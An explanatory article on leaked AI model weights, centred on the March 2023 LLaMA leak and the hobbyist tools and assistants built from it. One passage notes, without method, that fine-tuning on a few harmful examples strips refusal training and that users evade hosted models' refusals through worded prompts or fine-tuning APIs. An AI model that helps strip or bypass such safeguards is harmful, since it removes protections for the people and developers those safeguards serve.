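# Leaked AI model weights, from Meta's LLaMA in 2023 to Mistral's Miqu in 2024

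## Model weights and how developers control their release

AI model weights, the files that make a model work, leak when they reach people the developer hasn't approved, come out before the planned date, or spread in breach of the developer's conditions. The two best-known cases involve large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word (a "token"). In March 2023, LLaMA, which Meta had offered only to researchers it approved, appeared on a file-sharing network. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model under the name Miqu, and the French company Mistral AI soon confirmed that it was one of its own. Hobbyists quickly began running both models on their own computers.

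### What the files contain

A language model's weights, also called parameters, are a very large set of numbers that it uses to predict text. The model converts its input into numbers, then multiplies and adds them with the weights to calculate a score for each token that might come next. The weights stay fixed during this calculation. They are set during training, which starts with random values and adjusts them over many examples until the predictions improve. The final values determine how the model behaves, as the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, explained in a 2024 report on open models.

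*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) counts the numbers that make up the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts prompts of up to 1,024 tokens. It holds a list of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary and each position in the prompt, which makes 39.4 million. Twelve identical layers of calculation hold another 85 million, and 1,536 other numbers bring the total to 124,439,808.

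Someone who has a model's weight files can use the model without the training text, computing time and years of trial and error that went into making it. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It said a thief who got hold of such weights would still need the computing power to run the model, which it put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, which is the plan of how the layers fit together. The architecture is a small piece of information that an outsider might work out from the shape of the weights. Nobody had to do this for LLaMA, because Meta had published the code. The programmer Simon Willison described in *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro* how he got its two smaller versions running on a laptop.

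### How large a copy is

The size of the file depends on how many weights there are and how many bits (ones and zeros) the computer spends on each. Eight bits make a byte, so:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The largest LLaMA model had about 65 billion parameters. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, a common precision for distributing models, its weights take up about 130 GB. At 4 bits, they take up about 32.5 GB.

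The difference matters because a computer normally has to load the whole file into memory. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* puts typical memory in 2025 at 16 to 32 GB for a laptop, 32 to 64 GB for a desktop and 128 to 512 GB for machines in a university computing centre. The 4-bit file therefore fits on a good desktop, while the 16-bit file needs a computing centre machine.

**Quantization** shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Four-bit quantization, for example, rounds each weight to the nearest of sixteen levels. The instructions for the *quantize* tool in llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, list LLaMA 65B at 120 GB before quantization and 38.5 GB after. These sizes don't exactly match the number of weights multiplied by the nominal bits per weight, because the program counts in binary gigabytes, which are about 7 per cent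 larger than decimal ones, and its "4-bit" formats use 4.5 to 5 bits per weight to include a scaling factor for each block of weights.

An older table in the same instructions shows how much rounding raises a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Going from 16 bits to 4 raises perplexity from 5.91 to 6.16 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 5.25 to 5.39 for a 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model at 4 bits therefore still predicts text better than the smaller one at 16 bits, and its file is about half the size. People with limited memory do well to use the largest model that fits after rounding.

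Models have grown a great deal since then. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) does the same calculation for GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model with 754 billion parameters, and gets about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A single consumer hard drive can hold that, but very few people own a machine with enough memory to run the model at that precision.

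### What the holder of a copy can change

**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller and narrower set of examples. One team trained general-purpose models on hand-labelled social media posts until they could classify a post as for or against a politician. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and MBZUAI's *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026) calls it impractical in many cases for models with tens of billions of parameters.

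**Low-rank adapters (LoRA)** reduce the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training only a small set of extra numbers. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or 16.8 million in all, the adapter adds the product of two smaller tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers. The saving can be larger across a whole model. In *FinLoRA* (2024), the adapter for a version of Llama with 8.03 billion parameters has 4.72 million parameters, or 0.06 per cent as many.

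Adapters can be combined with quantization to save memory. According to *ModuLoRA* (2023), fine-tuning LLaMA 65B with LoRA took 360 GB of memory at full precision, 36.7 GB with the frozen weights at 4 bits, and 21.8 GB at 2 bits, which fits on one 24 GB graphics card. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, reports in its guide *LoRA Without Regret* on research in which well-configured adapters matched full fine-tuning with about 67 per cent of the computation.

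**Merging** combines existing models into a new one, often with no training. If a weight is 0.30 in a model fine-tuned for programming and 0.50 in a model fine-tuned from the same base for fiction, a simple merge sets it to the average, 0.40, and averages every other weight the same way. Other merges stack layers from different models. A model made from another's weights by any of these methods is a derivative.

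### Forms of release

Developers choose how much access to their models to allow. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and argued that each trades some control for some openness.

Some developers keep the weights on their own servers. People use the model through an app, or send requests from their own programs through an API (application programming interface), and receive only its answers. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 work this way. In a gated release, the developer gives the files only to applicants it has approved, as Meta did with LLaMA. A developer may also give customers early access under contract. These customers run the weights on their own machines, while the public gets them later or not at all. The model behind Miqu leaked from such an arrangement.

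Anyone may download open weights, generally under a licence. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls this form of release "non-gated downloadable" and distinguishes it from fully open release, where the developer also publishes the training data and code. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits almost any use, whereas Meta's Llama licences carry restrictions. The NTIA says that restrictions on use can be hard to enforce.

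Developers can also release a model in stages. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, the largest last. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the Chinese developer Z.AI, describe a similar process for its GLM-5.3 model in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A developer can open a closed model later but cannot close it again once the weights are public.

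### What a developer loses in a leak

When someone asks a hosted model for help writing malicious software, the developer's server checks the account, filters the request, passes it to the model, filters the answer, and keeps a record. Only the middle step uses the weights. Separate software on the developer's machines handles the other steps, so these controls apply only to users who go through the server. A person running a copy of the model at home runs it without any of them.

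| Control | Weights on the developer's servers | Weights with approved recipients | After a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning a user | Immediate | Can refuse new applicants or end an agreement | None |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | Every request | Only if the recipient installs filters | None |
| Monitoring use | Every request | Whatever recipients report | None |
| Updating the model | Reaches all users at once | Can send a new version | Old copies still run |
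| Withdrawing the model | Switch it off | Can demand deletion | Can ask websites to remove copies |

A developer that shares weights through a gated release gives up filtering and monitoring. It keeps a list of recipients and their promises about how they will use the model, but these stop being useful once the weights leak. A developer whose fully hosted model leaked would lose far more control, including filtering and monitoring.

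A leaked model keeps one safeguard, its training to refuse certain requests, because that training is stored in the weights. However, Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid this training, so a leak leaves almost no protection. Hosted models are better protected, but users still get past their refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and where a company sells fine-tuning through its API, customers have used it to weaken the safeguards.

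A leak can also be riskier than an open release, because a company that intends to publish a model's weights can prepare. It can keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns harmful abilities that users could later reactivate. It can also fine-tune the model for harm itself to test how dangerous it could become. A company that relies on keeping the model on its own servers may have done neither. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, warns that stolen weights could carry the risks of open ones without any of the mitigations.

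### Four routes out

The simplest way for weights to leak is for a recipient to pass them on, as happened with both LLaMA and Miqu. RAND apparently had these leaks in mind when it wrote of one known case, "and arguably two", in which a leading model of its time had leaked irreversibly. Gated release lets a developer choose who receives the weights, but it does not technically prevent recipients from sharing copies. The developer does know whom it supplied, however, and can invoke its agreement with them.

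An intruder who steals weights has not signed any agreement with the developer, who may not know the intruder's identity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. This appears to conflict with the case of NovelAI, an image-generation and fiction-writing service whose models spread online after an October 2022 break-in.

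Weights can also leak before their planned release date, as those of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did in July 2024. The developer already intended to publish them, so the leak only makes them public sooner, perhaps by a day. The leaker may well be someone with early access, so this route can overlap with the first.

Finally, a developer can publish weights without a check that its own rules require, as Microsoft researchers did with WizardLM-2 in April 2024. No outsider did anything wrong, and everyone who downloaded the model appeared to have permission. This is a leak only in the broad sense that the weights were released without meeting a condition the developer had set, but the practical problem is the same because other people already have copies.

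### How copies travel, and how owners object

Large files often spread by **torrent**, a method in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another. Someone with a 130 GB file posts a short link, and the first few people to use it receive different pieces and swap them. They can then keep supplying the whole file after the original uploader disconnects. The method is legitimate, and Mistral used it in December 2023 to officially release its Mixtral 8x7B model. But it needs no central server, so there is no single place from which to remove the file.

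An ordinary website has an owner, to whom a developer can send a **takedown notice**. In the United States this normally happens under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which shields a website from liability for its users' infringements if it acts on valid notices. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a company that finds its files in a stranger's repository (project folder) can send a notice stating, under penalty of perjury, that it owns the copyright and did not authorise the copy. GitHub disables the repository if the complaint covers all of it, but gives the user about one business day to make changes if the complaint covers only part. If the user sends a counter-notice, GitHub restores the material unless the company gives notice within 10 to 14 days that it has gone to court. Copies of the repository made by other users stay up unless the company identifies them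 too.

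## How LLaMA leaked in March 2023

Meta began offering LLaMA to researchers on 24 February 2023. Six days later, someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. By early on 5 March, anyone with enough disk space could download them all with one terminal command. The most detailed account of those days comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn. He helped spread the files and kept notes as he did so.

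### What Meta offered, and to whom

Meta announced in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it was "publicly releasing" a model in four sizes, 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B, named for their parameters in billions. Many people call the 33B model 30B because that is the name of its download folder. The models continued whatever text they received and were not chatbots, so a user who wanted to learn about relativity had to type the start of an explanation and let the model finish it.

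The models were very good for their size. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that went with the announcement, compares them on seven common-sense tests with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI offered only through its API. The 13B LLaMA scored higher than GPT-3 on five of the tests, with less than a tenth as many parameters. Its lead was wide on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions (78.1 against 60.5), and tiny on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage (79.2 against 78.9). The 7B model scored higher than GPT-3 on only two.

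Touvron and colleagues took GPT-3's scores from OpenAI's 2020 paper, so LLaMA was beating results nearly three years old. The more important comparison was with the large models people could already download for free, such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX. Touvron and colleagues considered none of these competitive with Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM or DeepMind's Chinchilla. They rated the largest LLaMA roughly level with Chinchilla and the full-size PaLM, though it trailed both on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

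Training the largest model, 65B, took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips, or about a million chip-hours. Presser said an A100 cost around $2 an hour to run. At that price, the final training run would cost about $2 million, excluding staff and failed attempts.

To "prevent misuse", Meta released LLaMA under a non-commercial licence and decided on applications for access case by case. Academic researchers could apply, as could people at industrial research laboratories and at government, civil society and academic organisations. Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* gave each recipient personal, revocable permission to use the model solely for non-commercial research. Recipients could not transfer that permission or license anyone else without Meta's written consent, and trying to do so automatically ended their own permission. Someone who got the files from a recipient therefore had no licence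 from Meta.

People disagreed about how strict the approval process was. Presser described the recipients as hand-picked research engineers and groups, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 319* (Clark, 2023) that the weights had gone to "seemingly anyone with a .edu address", the kind American universities issue. Neither gave a count of approved applicants. While drafting that newsletter in late February, Clark offered to bet $100 that the weights would be on a torrent service within six months, and they were on one before he published it on 6 March.

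### The post on 4chan

The best estimate for the first post is about 16:15 UTC on Thursday 2 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, the only report to give an hour, says a user called "llamanon" posted the torrent at around 9:45 pm IST on Thursday, presumably meaning India Standard Time (UTC+5:30). The post went up in a long-running thread on 4chan's technology board where people tried out chatbots for role-play.

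Other outlets date the leak to Friday 3 March, including The Verge (*Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*), CyberScoop (*Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*) and Computing (*Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*), although Computing relied on The Verge for much of its story. Time zones don't explain the difference, because at 16:15 UTC it was still Thursday everywhere from California to India. These outlets more likely dated the leak from the day it spread beyond 4chan. A single report is weak evidence for Thursday, but a reporter who looked up the hour of the post is more likely to have the day right.

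On the Friday, someone posted the torrent link on Meta's own GitHub page for LLaMA in a pull request, which is a proposal to change a project's files that the owner can accept or reject. The request was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently" and also linked to the Google form on which Meta took applications. Analytics India Magazine read this as a dig at the application process. Anyone reading the page could copy the torrent link, whether or not Meta accepted the request. A second request offered a torrent of an alternative set of weights.

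The sources also differ on what llamanon first posted. Analytics India Magazine mentions only the 7B and 65B models. But llamanon's *LLaMA INT8 Inference guide*, first published on 4 March, told 4chan users to download a torrent that held all four sizes. It also explained how to run the models and asked users to keep sharing the files after downloading them. Either the first post covered two sizes and a fuller torrent followed, or the magazine wrote "7B and 65B" where it meant "7B to 65B".

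Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called LLaMA the first proprietary AI model from a major technology firm to leak to the public. NovelAI's models had spread online five months earlier, but NovelAI was a small company.

### The link inside the torrent

Presser wanted to try LLaMA, but the torrent was going to take more than 16 hours to download, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them was a download script containing a working link to Meta's server. Meta had sent this personal link to an approved applicant, and whoever made the torrent had accidentally left it in.

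Presser downloaded the models directly from Meta at up to 220 megabytes a second. He then published a short program on GitHub, in a project called llama-dl, that let others download all four sizes through the leaker's link.

Meta had made the link for one applicant, but it worked for anyone who had it, so Meta's server evidently did not check who was using it. Every copy of the torrent contained the link, yet it still worked more than two and a half days after llamanon's post, if the Thursday date is right. Presser was surprised that nobody seemed to have noticed before him.

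Presser said Meta shut the link within two hours of his announcement. His *llama-dl* instructions, which he updated through the night under the username shawwn, give the time of closure as 2:43 am US Central time (08:43 UTC) on Sunday 5 March. The timing suggests that Meta was reacting to Presser's publicity, though the company did not say so.

Presser decided to replace Meta's server with one of his own. This would usually be expensive, because storage companies tend to charge for every gigabyte people download, and at 235 GB a copy, a thousand downloads come to 235 terabytes. He used Cloudflare's R2 storage service, which has no such charge. At 3:58 am he wrote that everything was on the mirror and that the program now downloaded from it. His notes show that this took 75 minutes, though he told The Verge the next day that it had taken 90.

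His announcement of the mirror had more than 140,000 views when he spoke to The Verge. He assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the model, but gave no download figures.

Presser conceded that knowingly using a private link meant for someone else might be illegal. He doubted that Meta would pursue anyone, because going after people for using what it advertised as open would damage its standing among researchers. In a later version of the instructions, shawwn warned that anyone who charged for access to the model should expect to hear from Meta's lawyers. He also thought his part made little difference, since the torrent was already available and determined people could get the files anyway.

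### How long a copy took

The full set, with all four models and a few small supporting files, came to 235,164,838,073 bytes. Dividing that by the speed of the connection gives the download time. At 220 MB a second, for example:

235,164,838,073 ÷ 220,000,000 ≈ 1,069 seconds, or about 18 minutes

| Where the files came from | Speed | Time for the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's server, at its fastest | 220 MB/s | 18 minutes |
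| Presser's mirror | 40 MB/s | 98 minutes |
| The torrent, as of 4 March | 11 MB/s | 5 hours 56 minutes |

The 220 MB figure was a peak, but Presser came close to it in one full download from Meta's server, which took 19 minutes 21 seconds and averaged about 200 MB a second. Elsewhere in the same instructions he gave an average of 120 MB a second, at which the download would take 33 minutes, close to the half hour he remembered in the interview. The mirror's speed comes from another timed download, which took 98 minutes 13 seconds. The torrent figure is the least stable of the three because a torrent's speed depends on how many people are sharing. Presser first faced a wait of more than 16 hours, which implies about 4 MB a second or less.

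Disabling the link therefore achieved little. Even at the slower average of 120 MB a second, anyone who heard about the link in about the first 90 minutes had time to finish downloading before Meta disabled it. For the next 75 minutes, newcomers had to use the torrent. After that, they could use a mirror, which took about five times as long as Meta's server.

### Whether the files were genuine

A torrent labeled LLaMA could have contained something else, so people had reason to check the files. A quick test is to compare their size with the parameter count that Touvron and colleagues published. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter, the number of bytes should be twice that count.

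| Model | Size of the weight files (bytes) | Bytes ÷ 2 | Parameters in Meta's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 13,476,939,516 | 6.74 billion | 6.7 billion |
| 13B | 26,032,669,398 | 13.02 billion | 13.0 billion |
| 33B | 65,063,052,396 | 32.53 billion | 32.5 billion |
| 65B | 130,591,675,592 | 65.30 billion | 65.2 billion |

The four published counts add up to 117.4 billion parameters, or 234.8 billion bytes at 16-bit precision. The leak's actual size is 0.16 per cent higher, a gap small enough to come from rounding and from the way Meta split the larger models across several files. So the leak contained all four models, unquantized, at 16-bit precision. This test checks only size, however, so a file of random numbers of the right length would also pass.

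Presser ran a much stronger check, apparently just to reassure people that his program was safe. A torrent link includes a fingerprint computed from the files, and torrent software compares every piece it holds with that fingerprint before sharing it. He downloaded the files with his program, which was still fetching them from Meta's server at that point, and then opened the torrent in the same folder. The torrent software began sharing immediately, which showed that Meta's files and the torrent's were identical.

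Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer with access to the official version that Meta distributed, independently compared it with the leaked one and told The Verge that they matched. Other researchers who had downloaded the torrent also told the outlet it was legitimate. Meta soon sent takedown requests that described copies of the model as its property, which left little doubt that the leak was authentic.

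For a few days, the leaked model seemed to write badly. People on Twitter shared rambling output and concluded that Meta had oversold it. Presser was sceptical too, because the 30B version didn't seem to know who Captain Picard from *Star Trek* was. He then found that the fault was in the default settings of Meta's text generation program. In his view, they made the choice of each next word too random and did nothing to discourage repetition, so the model kept repeating itself. After changing them, he judged LLaMA to be very close to the GPT-3 model that OpenAI was selling. This was one enthusiast's impression from a few hours of *Star Trek* prompts, but it agrees with the benchmark scores in Meta's paper.

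### What Meta said

Meta gave several outlets the same statement, saying it had shared LLaMA for research, as it had earlier models, and that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". It said it still believed its approach balanced responsibility and openness. The Verge attributed the statement to Joelle Pineau, the managing director of Meta AI, while Vice and CyberScoop attributed it to a spokesperson.

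Meta's word "tried" understated what had happened, since the full set had already been available for public download for days. Vice noted that Meta did not deny the leak. When The Verge asked whether the files were authentic and where they came from, Meta refused to answer.

Computing reported that Meta said it would continue to share LLaMA with approved researchers. *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I. research* (Guzman, 2023) reported that the company also said it would not give up its open research practices.

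Chris Meserole, who directed an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought the result was worse than either a closed or an open release. He told CyberScoop that the model was still relatively closed to the public, yet available to every malicious actor who looked for it. He was right that the approval process now held back mainly the people who respected it, since university researchers who wanted a proper licence still had to apply and wait when anyone willing to ignore the licence could find the model with a search engine. But many of those who ignored the process were hobbyists with no bad intentions, as the 4chan thread and Presser's followers show.

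Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that companies would find it harder to release anything if people did not respect good-faith attempts to share technology.

### Who leaked it

Reports from the time do not name the leaker. The leaker appears to have been an approved applicant, because the torrent contained a link that Meta had sent to one. Presser did not believe the leaker worked at Meta. It is less certain that the applicant was llamanon, since the applicant could have given the files and the script to someone else who then made the torrent.

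Llamanon stayed active after the first post. The guide of 4 March opens with "llamanon here", and its author was still editing it on the evening of 5 March, hours after Meta had closed the link. The guide contains almost no personal information except that the author used Linux and had no Windows machine.

Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier code in the model, and that Meta had put it there specifically to catch leakers. This probably misdescribes the download link. Presser, who examined the files, described a link in a script and mentioned no hidden mark in the weights. A personal link is also an ordinary way to deliver files to approved people, so it doesn't show that Meta had planned for a leak.

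Presser thought Meta could identify the applicant by comparing the link with its list of links sent out, and said he would be shocked if it didn't look. It is not publicly known whether Meta did. Because the torrent still worked, Analytics India Magazine suggested that Meta had taken no action in the first few days, but identifying the leaker would not have stopped the torrent.

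## What was built on LLaMA, and how quickly

About 28 hours after llamanon's post on 4chan, a programmer started a project for running LLaMA 13B on a single gaming card. By 13 March, hobbyists had the smallest LLaMA model working on a phone, and a Stanford team had turned it into an assistant for less than $600. Four more assistants built on LLaMA had appeared by 3 April. Several of the best-known projects came from universities, which could get the weights from Meta, so the leak may not account for all of this work.

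### Fitting LLaMA onto one machine

At 16 bits per weight, the 13B model takes up 26 GB, slightly too much for the 24 GB of memory on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card. Eric Wang, who goes by tloen on GitHub, adapted Meta's code to store each weight in 8 bits and removed the parts that split the model across several chips. He created the project, *llama-int8*, at 20:19 UTC on Friday 3 March, according to its entry in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. In a modified copy, also called *llama-int8*, the user jorahn listed about 15.5 GB of memory for the 13B model, well within the card's limit.

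The 65B model needs about 65 GB of memory at 8 bits per weight, which fits on one 80 GB A100. By the morning of 5 March, a member of the forum Hacker News was running it that way on an A100 rented for $1.50 an hour. He thought the output was at least as good as that of davinci, the largest GPT-3 model.

Four-bit versions took a few days longer. cedrickchee (2023), in *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer*, saved a copy of a guide whose writers had added 4-bit instructions on 9 March. By 11 March, people were already sharing a second set of ready-made 4-bit files by torrent. Newcomers no longer had to shrink the weights themselves, though the guide still told them to download the full-size files as well. The guide lists how much memory a graphics card needs for each model:

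| Model | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 10 GB | 6 GB |
| 13B | 20 GB | 10 GB |
| 30B | 40 GB | 20 GB |
| 65B | 80 GB | 40 GB |

At 4 bits, two 24 GB gaming cards could hold the largest model between them.

### llama.cpp

Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, wrote a program in C and C++ that ran LLaMA on a computer's ordinary processor, without a graphics card, using 4-bit weights. He published it on the evening of 10 March. In the first instructions for *llama.cpp* (2023), he said he had "hacked" it together in an evening and had no idea whether it worked correctly. He had tried only the 7B model, whose text started coherently but usually got much worse after 30 to 40 tokens.

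Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, described running the 7B model on his laptop one night and the 13B model the next morning. The files were about 4 GB and just under 8 GB. He had expected to wait a few more years to run a GPT-3-class model on his own machine, since such models usually needed several A100-class chips at $8,000 or more each.

Over the weekend, Artem Andreenko got the 7B model working on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized hobbyist computer, with 4 GB of memory. It took about 10 seconds per token, so a hundred-word answer would have taken over 20 minutes. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* lists what came next. On 12 March, a developer called cocktailpeanut released Dalai, which let people run LLaMA with a couple of short commands. On 13 March, Anish Thite got llama.cpp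 running on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, and a day later it ran on an older Pixel 5 at one token per second.

By 5 April, 19,000 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked, llama.cpp. Justine (2023), a volunteer on the project, explained a change that halved the memory the program needed. Until then, the program had copied the weights from the disk into its own memory, while the operating system often held another copy. The new version used the operating system's copy directly. A 4-bit 30B model, at 20 GB, then ran comfortably on a PC with 32 GB of memory. An anonymous contributor from 4chan known as Slaren was the first to add this change to the program, for the 7B model.

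### How Stanford made Alpaca

LLaMA could continue a text but had no training in following instructions. A Stanford team supplied that training and announced the result, Alpaca, on 13 March. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, described the method, and Willison reproduced the prompt they used. It worked like this:

1. The team took 175 instructions with answers, which people had written by hand for an earlier project called Self-Instruct. One asks for an explanation of the idiom "black sheep".
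2. A script picked three of these at random and put them at the top of a list of 20 tasks. It then asked text-davinci-003, a model OpenAI sold through its API, to complete the list. The prompt called for varied verbs and kinds of task, and for answers under 100 words. Each request could therefore produce up to 17 new examples.
3. The team repeated this until it had 52,000 different instructions with answers.
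4. It then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on them, so that the model answered instructions much as text-davinci-003 had.

The examples cost less than $500, or about one cent each. Requesting many at a time lowered the cost, because the long prompt had to be sent only once per batch. At 17 examples per request, 52,000 examples need about 3,100 requests.

Fine-tuning Alpaca took three hours on eight A100s, or 24 chip-hours, and cost less than $100. According to figures in LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the announcement of a later chatbot, Meta had used 82,000 chip-hours to train the original 7B model, about 3,400 times as many. Alpaca was cheap because Meta had already paid to train a model that could write fluent English, and OpenAI had paid to train one that could respond to requests.

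Taori and colleagues gave three reasons for limiting Alpaca to academic research: LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models to develop competing ones, and Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures.

The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The students were surprised by the result and warned that the test was limited in scale and variety. Alpaca also made things up. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it has not been since 1974.

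The team published its data and training recipe but not the weights, because it wanted Meta's guidance first. Others did not wait.

### The assistants that followed

Wang, who wrote the 8-bit code, uploaded the first files of *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023) on the same day as Stanford's announcement. He used Stanford's examples but trained a low-rank adapter instead of the full model. The training took less than five hours on one RTX 4090. By 14 March, he had published the adapter for anyone to download. His to-do list included "Better disclaimers about why using LLaMA without permission is very bad!"

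By 16 March, the hosting company Replicate had trained its own copy of Alpaca and written instructions for doing the same (Willison 2023, *Train and run Stanford Alpaca on your own machine*). Three larger projects came out between late March and 3 April.

| Model | Date in 2023 | Base model | Training data | Reported cost | Result its makers reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13 March | 7B | 52,000 examples from text-davinci-003 | Under $600 | 90 wins, 89 losses against text-davinci-003 |
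| Alpaca-LoRA | 13–14 March | 7B | Alpaca's examples | Five hours on one gaming card | Similar to Alpaca, perhaps with more small mistakes |
| GPT4All | Late March | 7B | 437,605 examples from GPT-3.5-Turbo | About $1,300 | Predicted reference answers better than an Alpaca-LoRA model |
| Vicuna | 30 March | 13B | About 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT | About $300 | 92 per cent of ChatGPT's score, with GPT-4 as judge |
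| Koala | 3 April | 13B | Conversations with ChatGPT and public datasets | Under $100 | Tied with or beat ChatGPT in over half of comparisons |

The reported costs cover different things. *GPT4All* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023) gives a total that includes experiments and $500 in OpenAI fees, and puts the final training run alone at about $100. LMSYS, the group from several universities that made Vicuna, paid nothing for its data because ChatGPT users had posted the conversations on a site called ShareGPT. It also cut the bill for the 13B model from around $1,000 to $300 by renting spare computing capacity that the provider could take back at any moment.

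LMSYS put 80 questions to each chatbot and had GPT-4 mark every answer out of 10. Vicuna scored 638 in total, which is 92 per cent of ChatGPT's 693. This does not mean that Vicuna could do 92 per cent of what ChatGPT could. LMSYS itself called the test "non-scientific" and found GPT-4 a poor judge of mathematics and code.

In *Koala*, Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) at Berkeley had about 100 crowd workers compare answers to 180 real user questions. Even if Koala "tied with or beat" ChatGPT in most cases, the workers could still have preferred ChatGPT outright in nearly half.

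Anand and colleagues later ran many of these models through the same seven tests of reasoning and common sense, and the gains nearly vanish:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, before fine-tuning | 61.0 |
| GPT4All 7B | 60.3 |
| Alpaca 7B | 62.5 |
| Alpaca-LoRA 7B | 62.8 |
| LLaMA 13B, before fine-tuning | 63.0 |
| Koala 13B | 62.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 63.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 75.7 |

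Alpaca had tied with text-davinci-003 in Stanford's comparison, but here it trails by 13 points, probably because a few hours of fine-tuning taught LLaMA the style of a good answer without adding much knowledge or reasoning ability. Geng and colleagues suspected something similar of Koala, writing that small models may pick up the confident style of larger ones before they become as accurate. Still, someone who wanted help drafting an email might care more about style, and an assistant that answers requests is far easier to use than a model that only continues text.

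### Delta weights

Publishing a fine-tuned LLaMA in full would also have meant republishing Meta's model. The Koala team avoided this by releasing what *Koala*, the model's download page, calls a "weights diff", also known as delta weights. For each weight, they subtracted LLaMA's value from Koala's and published only the difference. Here is how that works with three made-up weights:

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
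|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.53 | −0.26 | 0.10 |
| Published difference | +0.03 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

Someone who has the original weights can add the differences to them to recover the fine-tuned model (0.50 + 0.03 = 0.53, and so on). The three differences alone cannot produce sensible text, and nobody can work out the original weights from them, since +0.03 could just as well be the step from −1.20 to −1.17.

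Only people whom Meta had approved were therefore supposed to be able to use Koala, but copies of LLaMA were widely available online. In *Koala*, a user called TheBlokeAI gave the commands he had used to download a stranger's copy of LLaMA 7B from Hugging Face, add Koala's differences and save the result. He then posted the complete model for anyone to download. The hosting company Featherless' page for the model, *Koala-7B-HF* (2023), dates it to 7 April, four days after Koala was announced.

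An adapter like Wang's also works only with the original weights, but it is far smaller than a full set of delta weights, which has one number for every weight in the model.

### The Google memo

On 4 May, the newsletter SemiAnalysis published an internal Google document arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over people working with free models. Patel and Ahmad (2023) said in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* that they had verified the document and that an anonymous person had shared it on a public chat server. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) named the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google.

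Sernau treated the leak as the turning point. In early March, he wrote, outsiders got "their first really capable foundation model", and within about a month they had versions that followed instructions, ran on phones and handled images. He thought low-rank adapters explained much of the speed. An adapter for a popular model size cost about $100, and people could build on each other's adapters, so improvements accumulated without anyone retraining the model from scratch. A company with a giant model could not try new ideas nearly as often.

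He also thought licences held back individuals less than companies, because nobody could practically prosecute every hobbyist. He thought Meta was the one clear winner, because it could put any improvement people made to its model into its own products.

The memo is good evidence that at least one well-placed engineer thought the leak had changed the industry, but weaker evidence that he was right. Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed with it, as did other researchers they had asked. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later said he believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions.

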